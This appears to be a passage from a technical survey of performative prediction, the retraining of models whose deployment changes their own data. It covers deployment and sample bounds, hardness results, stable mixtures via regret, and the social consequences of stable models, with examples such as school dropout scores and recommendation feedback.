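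The second referee had a point about the proofs, which reuse the earlier paper's assumptions and contraction argument. The convergence rate from single samples is new. After the authors' reply, this referee agreed that the theoretical result was important and supported acceptance. The meta-review also treated the concern about overlap as settled. The published appendix plots full retraining beside lazy deploy in the Gaussian example, but full retraining there has access to the whole distribution, so the plot can't show which method needs fewer samples.

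### Logarithmically many deployments

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (posted in November 2020 and published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2023) showed that the number of deployments needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, while the number of samples still grows as 1/δ.

Treating the shift in the data as a bias in the gradient also explains how long a round should be. The bound on that bias depends only on the deployed model, so collecting more samples within a round does not reduce it. Long rounds therefore waste samples early on, when the deployed model is far from stable, and become useful once noise is the larger source of error.

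Accordingly, their method works in stages. Within a stage, the step size η is constant and every round has the same length,

J = (1 + 1/((2γ − εβ)η)) · log((2γ − εβ)/(γ − εβ)), rounded up

Each round reduces the expected squared distance by a factor of at least 2 − ρ, until it approaches a noise floor of at most 2σ²η/(γ − εβ), where σ² bounds the variance of the sampled gradient. The next stage halves η, which halves the floor and roughly doubles J. For example, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a round grows from 9 samples to 16 when η drops from 0.1 to 0.05.

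The exact statement is their Corollary 9.3. If ρ is below 1 and the developer knows an upper limit Δ on the initial squared distance, the method reaches an expected squared distance of δ with a number of deployments of order

(1/(1 − ρ)) · [log(Δ/δ) + log(σ²/((1 − ρ)κγ²δ))]

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Halving δ adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas under Corollary 3.4 it multiplies them by 2^(1/α). Drusvyatskiy and Xiao describe the sample count as essentially the same as greedy deploy's. As a function of δ it is, but as ρ approaches 1 their bound is larger by a factor of order (1/(1 − ρ)) · log(1/(1 − ρ)). The number of deployments also grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

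The extra samples may come from the proof and not from lazy deployment itself. Take the noisy counterexample from the last section, with β = γ = 1 and each new model equal to the average of its round, and let every round be r times as long as the one before. If rε² is below 1, the recursion there gives an expected squared distance of σ²/((1 − rε²)n) after a long round of n samples. All the rounds together contain about nr/(r − 1) samples. For a given δ, this total is smallest at r = 1/ε, where it equals

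σ²/((1 − ε)²δ)

which is exactly what greedy deploy needs in the same example. With ε = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, both methods use about 40,000 samples. Greedy deploy makes 40,000 deployments and lazy deploy about 15.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao found something similar in a simulation. They estimated the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution in which each coordinate of the estimate shifts the other coordinate of the data. The staged method, limited to 20 deployments, performed about as well as deploying after every sample.

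### Losses that are not convex

All of these counts assume strong convexity. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that without convexity, one can't expect to reach an exactly stable model. Qiang Li and Hoi-To Wai study this case in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*. They use the squared length of a model's average gradient to measure how close it comes to the weaker target described in the last section.

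No fixed quantity is sure to fall during training. A small gradient step lowers the loss on the current data in proportion to the step size η. Deploying the model then changes the data, which can raise the loss by up to λε times the distance the model moved, where λ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. That distance is also proportional to η, so smaller steps shrink both the decrease in loss and the possible increase. Near a stable model the decrease vanishes, but noise in the samples keeps the model moving.

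This is the source of the residual errors that the last section mentioned. If the sampled gradient has variance at most σ², the bounds on the squared gradient after long training are

greedy: 4λεσ + 4λ²ε²

lazy, K samples per round: 8√2 · λεσ/√K + 16λ²ε²

Longer rounds shrink only the noise term. Greedy deploy can get part of this reduction by averaging several samples in each step, and with exact gradients its residual is also of order ε². Even with very long rounds, the lazy bound is lower only if λε is below σ/3. Taken literally, these bounds imply that lazy deploy is better when influence is weak compared with the noise, which is the opposite of the 2020 paper's advice.

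Li and Wai's experiments don't follow the bounds that closely. They trained a small neural network to filter spam on a dataset of 4,601 emails, with simulated spammers who altered their messages to get past the filter. They compared how many samples each method needed to reduce the squared gradient to 10⁻⁴. Lazy deploy did better relative to greedy deploy when they raised the spammers' response strength from 10 to 10,000. In a synthetic problem with a linear classifier, greedy deploy settled at a gradient that grew with ε, and redeploying every 5 or 10 samples instead lowered that gradient.

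The nonconvex guarantees need no limit on ρ, but they require a loss that either stays bounded or changes at a limited rate with the data. The squared loss in the Gaussian example meets neither condition unless the data and parameters are bounded. The guarantees also don't ensure convergence to a stable model when influence is strong, because the permitted residual grows with ε².

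## Retraining when the model's influence is strong or abrupt

The 2020 guarantees assume that a slightly different model produces slightly different data. This assumption is doubtful wherever people use a cutoff to make decisions. For example, if a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some value, a tiny change in one student's prediction can determine whether that student gets help.

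### Acting on a cutoff

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2025 study of this system, by Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe, as evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at a cutoff in the score and is much higher for students below it. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe were cautious about whether the system had raised graduation rates at all. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department didn't tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what they did.

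The data as a whole can also change gradually even when each student's response jumps at the cutoff. If scores vary smoothly across a large population, a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff, so the sensitivity ε may be large but finite. No finite ε exists if many students share a score and cross together.

A school can illustrate an extreme case from *Performative Prediction*. The school makes one graduation forecast θ, between 0 and 1, for a group of identical students, and helps them only if θ is at most ½. With help they all graduate (z = 1), and without it none do (z = 0). The loss is (z − θ)².

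If the school forecasts 0, everyone graduates, so it refits to 1. Then nobody gets help, nobody graduates, and it refits to 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No stable model exists, because a stable forecast would have to equal the outcome it causes, and neither 0 nor 1 does. The optimal forecast is ½, with a loss of ¼, but the school would abandon it at the next refit because every student it helped would have graduated.

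### Hardness just above ρ = 1

A stable model exists for any ρ if the data respond continuously to the model, the loss is strongly convex and the parameters have a bounded range, but finding one may be infeasible. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-hard even when ρ is barely above 1. Problems in the class PPAD, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for solving them.

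Their argument hides an arbitrary fixed-point problem inside a retraining problem. Take any continuous map T from the permitted range to itself, and let every data point be

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

with loss ½‖θ − z‖². A model is stable exactly when z = θ, which means T(θ) = θ. When λ is small, the data nearly copy the model, so ρ is close to 1 however complicated T is. But a small λ also shrinks errors. A model that misses its own data by δ misses the fixed point of T by δ/λ, so solving the original problem takes a very accurate answer.

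This is why the hardness result ties ρ to the accuracy. The accuracy is measured by δ, the most that the loss could fall, judging by the gradient, if the developer switched to another model. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the problem is hard for ρ up to about 1 + 68δ, which is 1.07 at δ = 0.001. It stays hard when the loss is quadratic and the data are a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, provided that each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Without those limits, finding the stable model would only require solving linear equations. They also found an efficient algorithm for ρ up to 1 plus a term of order δ⁴, so the problem does not become hard as soon as ρ exceeds 1.

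These results concern the worst case. In the earlier example with z = 1 − 1.5θ, greedy deploy converges to the stable model even though ρ = 1.5.

### Regret and stable mixtures

In February 2026, Farina and Perdomo showed that a developer can avoid both obstacles by drawing a model at random from a set for each prediction. The set is a stable mixture if no single model has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

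The school could mix forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 in equal parts. Half the students then graduate, and the average loss is about 0.255. The best single forecast for those outcomes is 0.50, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within 0.005. An equal mixture of 0 and 1, which is in effect what retraining produces, is not stable. Its loss is 1, and a forecast of 0.50 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes.

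The proof uses regret. Suppose the developer deploys θ₁, …, θ_T in turn and observes one data point zₜ from each D(θₜ). Then

Regret_T = Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

With a no-regret algorithm, this total grows more slowly than T, even if an adversary picks each data point after seeing the current model. Data that depend on the model are no worse than data an adversary could pick, so the guarantee also holds for performative prediction.

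Farina and Perdomo proved that the equal mixture of θ₁, …, θ_T is stable to within Regret_T/T, whatever the distribution map. To see why, fix any rival model θ′. The mixture's expected loss exceeds the rival's by

(1/T) Σₜ E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

This average splits into two parts. The first is the same average computed on the observed points zₜ, which is at most Regret_T/T by the definition of regret. The second is the average difference between the expected and observed values. Earlier data determine θₜ before the developer draws zₜ, so each difference has mean zero given the past, and their sum also has mean zero. The proof never compares D(θₜ) with the distribution under any other model, so it holds even if the distribution changes abruptly between models.

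Greedy deploy is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is convex and the developer moves back to the nearest permitted model whenever a step leaves the range. Let G be the largest possible gradient and B the greatest distance between two permitted models. The known regret bounds then give

convex loss, steps B/(G√t): gap at most 3GB/(2√T)

strongly convex loss, steps 1/(γt): gap at most G²(1 + log T)/(2γT)

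With G = B = γ = 1 and 10,000 deployments, these are 0.015 and 0.0005. The squared loss in the travel-time example falls between the two cases because it is convex but not strongly convex at every data point. For such losses, a different algorithm, the online Newton step, achieves a gap of order d log T/T, where d is the number of parameters.

These rates hold on average over possible training runs. For the mixture from a single run, Farina and Perdomo's bound has an extra term of roughly √(d/T), and they leave open whether the faster rate also holds in that case.

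Retraining becomes a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses if the developer fits each model to all past data instead of only the latest. In the school example, each forecast is then the average of all earlier outcomes. Starting from 0, the forecasts are

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

Farina and Perdomo's printed formula shows the forecasts approaching ½ from below, but the rule gives values at or above ½. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, but the forecasts no longer follow them. The mixture's loss is within about 0.19 of the best fixed forecast's loss after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000.

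### A guarantee about average loss

The 2020 theorem for greedy deploy bounds the distance between the latest model and a fixed point. The 2026 theorem bounds only a gap in average loss, so the deployed models may keep changing and the last one may be far from stable. To use the 2026 guarantee, the developer has to keep drawing from the whole collection, including the early models.

Even when ρ is below 1, a stable mixture can be far from the stable model, as an example in the appendix to the later paper by Farina and Perdomo shows. In the example, every data point z equals 2θ/3, the loss is ½(θ − z)², and the only stable model is θ = 0, which has zero loss. But a mixture that uses θ = 0 a quarter of the time and θ = 1 the rest of the time is also exactly stable. Its average loss is 1/24, and no fixed model has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

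The theorem also requires a bounded range, and a model can be stable only because of that bound. In the earlier counterexample with z = 1 + 1.5θ, the model diverged. If the developer permits only values of θ between −10 and 10, greedy deploy starting from 0 climbs to 10 and stops. The data there equal 16, and 10 is the closest permitted value, so the model counts as stable. With a limit of 100, it would have climbed to 100. Farina and Perdomo conclude that common algorithms prevent runaway feedback, but in this case only the limit on θ stops it.

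### Stability in fewer deployments

Greedy deploy needs about 1/δ deployments to bring the loss gap down to δ when the loss is strongly convex, and about 1/δ² when it is only convex. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo reduced this to about d log(1/δ) for any distribution map. Their cutting-plane method keeps a region of candidate models and repeats three steps:

1. The algorithm proposes a model θₜ from well inside the region.
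2. The developer deploys it, collects a batch of samples and averages their gradients to get gₜ.
3. The algorithm discards every candidate θ′ for which gₜ·(θₜ − θ′) is negative.

For a convex loss, gₜ·(θₜ − θ′) is the most by which θ′ could beat θₜ on the data from D(θₜ), apart from sampling error. The remaining candidates are therefore those that might beat every model deployed so far on the data from that model's own distribution. The cuts shrink the region's volume geometrically, so after about d log(1/δ) cuts, no candidate can beat all the deployed models by more than a small margin.

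Each candidate now fails to beat at least one deployed model, though which one may vary by candidate. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that the deployed models can be mixed with a single set of weights so that no candidate beats the mixture. The developer computes these weights from the recorded gradients, without further deployments.

With 10 parameters and δ = 10⁻⁴, the method needs about d log(1/δ) ≈ 92 deployments, compared with 10,000 for greedy deploy on a strongly convex loss (ignoring constants and smaller factors). With a million parameters, the method needs about 9 million deployments, more than greedy deploy. The method also uses more samples than greedy deploy, about d/δ in total for strongly convex losses and d/δ² for convex ones.

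Farina and Perdomo proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when δ is below a constant divided by d. They built problems in which deploying θ reveals the value and gradient of an unknown convex function at θ, and the average of any stable mixture nearly minimizes that function. Known lower bounds on the number of queries needed for convex optimization therefore apply to the number of deployments. The loss in these problems is linear, so the result does not rule out fewer deployments for strongly convex losses. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's method, whose deployment count has no factor of d, needs fewer in some such cases, but only for ρ below 1.

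When ρ is at most 1, the developer can dispense with the randomness. The cutting-plane method can produce mixtures that meet a slightly stricter condition, in which the gradient estimate gₜ·(θₜ − θ′) takes the place of the actual difference in loss. If such a mixture is stable to within δ, its mean is a single model whose loss gap is at most

δ + ((εβ − γ)/2) × (a sum of average squared distances)

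The second term is zero or negative when εβ ≤ γ, so the mean is also stable to within δ. This is the first guarantee from finite samples at exactly ρ = 1. Without this stricter condition, the mean can be unstable. In the example with data at 2θ/3, the mixture's mean is ¾, which produces data at ½. Averaging also fails in the school example, where the mean is slightly above ½ and nobody graduates.

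For some nonconvex losses, even approximately stable mixtures don't exist. In Farina and Perdomo's example, the data point z always equals the deployed model θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every model therefore has the highest possible loss, 1, on its own data. For any mixture, either always using θ = 0 or always using θ = 1 would lower the average loss on the data that mixture produces by at least ¼. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, so these guarantees don't cover them in general.

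### What stability is worth to the people affected

In one problem from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, the only stable model is also the worst. The data z equal εθ, and the loss is ½θ² − zθ. With ε = 0.75, each full retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model approaches 0. But the loss after deployment is −¼θ², which is highest at 0. If θ can range from −10 to 10, either end has a loss of −25. For any ε between ½ and 1, the 2020 guarantees apply and retraining converges to the worst model.

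A similar failure can occur without a loss that rewards large values. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found one in ordinary forecasting. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between a forecast of ½ and one just above ½ matches the average outcome and is stable to within any accuracy the forecaster wants. Its squared loss is about ¼, the same as forecasting ½ for a fair coin toss. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time, respectively.

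But if the event is graduation, those two forecasts have the same loss and opposite consequences for the students. Squared loss measures accuracy, so finding the optimal model doesn't help if accuracy is the wrong goal. Perdomo notes that a developer can instead choose a loss that rewards good outcomes.

The school example has the same problem. Under the optimal forecast of ½, every student gets help and graduates. Farina and Perdomo point out that the stable mixture concentrates near ½ and is therefore also optimal in the limit. Its loss approaches ¼, but about half of its forecasts are slightly above ½, so only about half the students graduate. Although the students are identical, which of them get help depends on the random draw.

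### When the data depend on every past model

A music service's recommendations can shape a listener's taste for years, so today's data may depend on every model the service has deployed. Farina and Perdomo extended their regret argument to this case without restricting how past models affect the data. The developer's average loss is still within Regret_T/T of the best fixed model's average loss on the data that actually arose.

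This guarantee is weaker than a stable mixture because it applies only to past deployments. The developer can't use it to decide what to deploy next, since drawing from the old models again could produce quite different data.

The least-squares model that Hardt analyzed gives a more specific answer because it assumes more about the data. On a video platform, the fixed signal s might be a video's quality, and the feedback strength b might be how much extra watching comes from promoting videos with high predictions. With b = 3 and a quadratic penalty of weight 6, the predictions settle at s/4 under retraining. They are too small, but they rank the videos by quality.

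Without the penalty, the stable model satisfies f = s + 3f, so f = −s/2, which ranks the videos in reverse. If s is measured relative to the average, this model correctly predicts that the best videos will get the least watch time, because it gives them the least promotion. Here the penalty improves the ranking by moving the platform away from the stable model.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. If 10% of each new training set is human text, each round removes 10% of the remaining difference between the model and human writing, so 22 rounds remove 90% of the initial difference. If the developer keeps all old data and adds new text in the same proportions, the difference after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−0.1). A tenfold reduction then takes on the order of 10 billion rounds, because each new batch is the same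 size and so makes up a shrinking share of the data.

Both calculations assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out the gradual loss of rare phrases when a model trains on finite samples of its own output. They also treat human writing as fixed. If people pick up habits from the model output they read, human text is no longer independent of the model.
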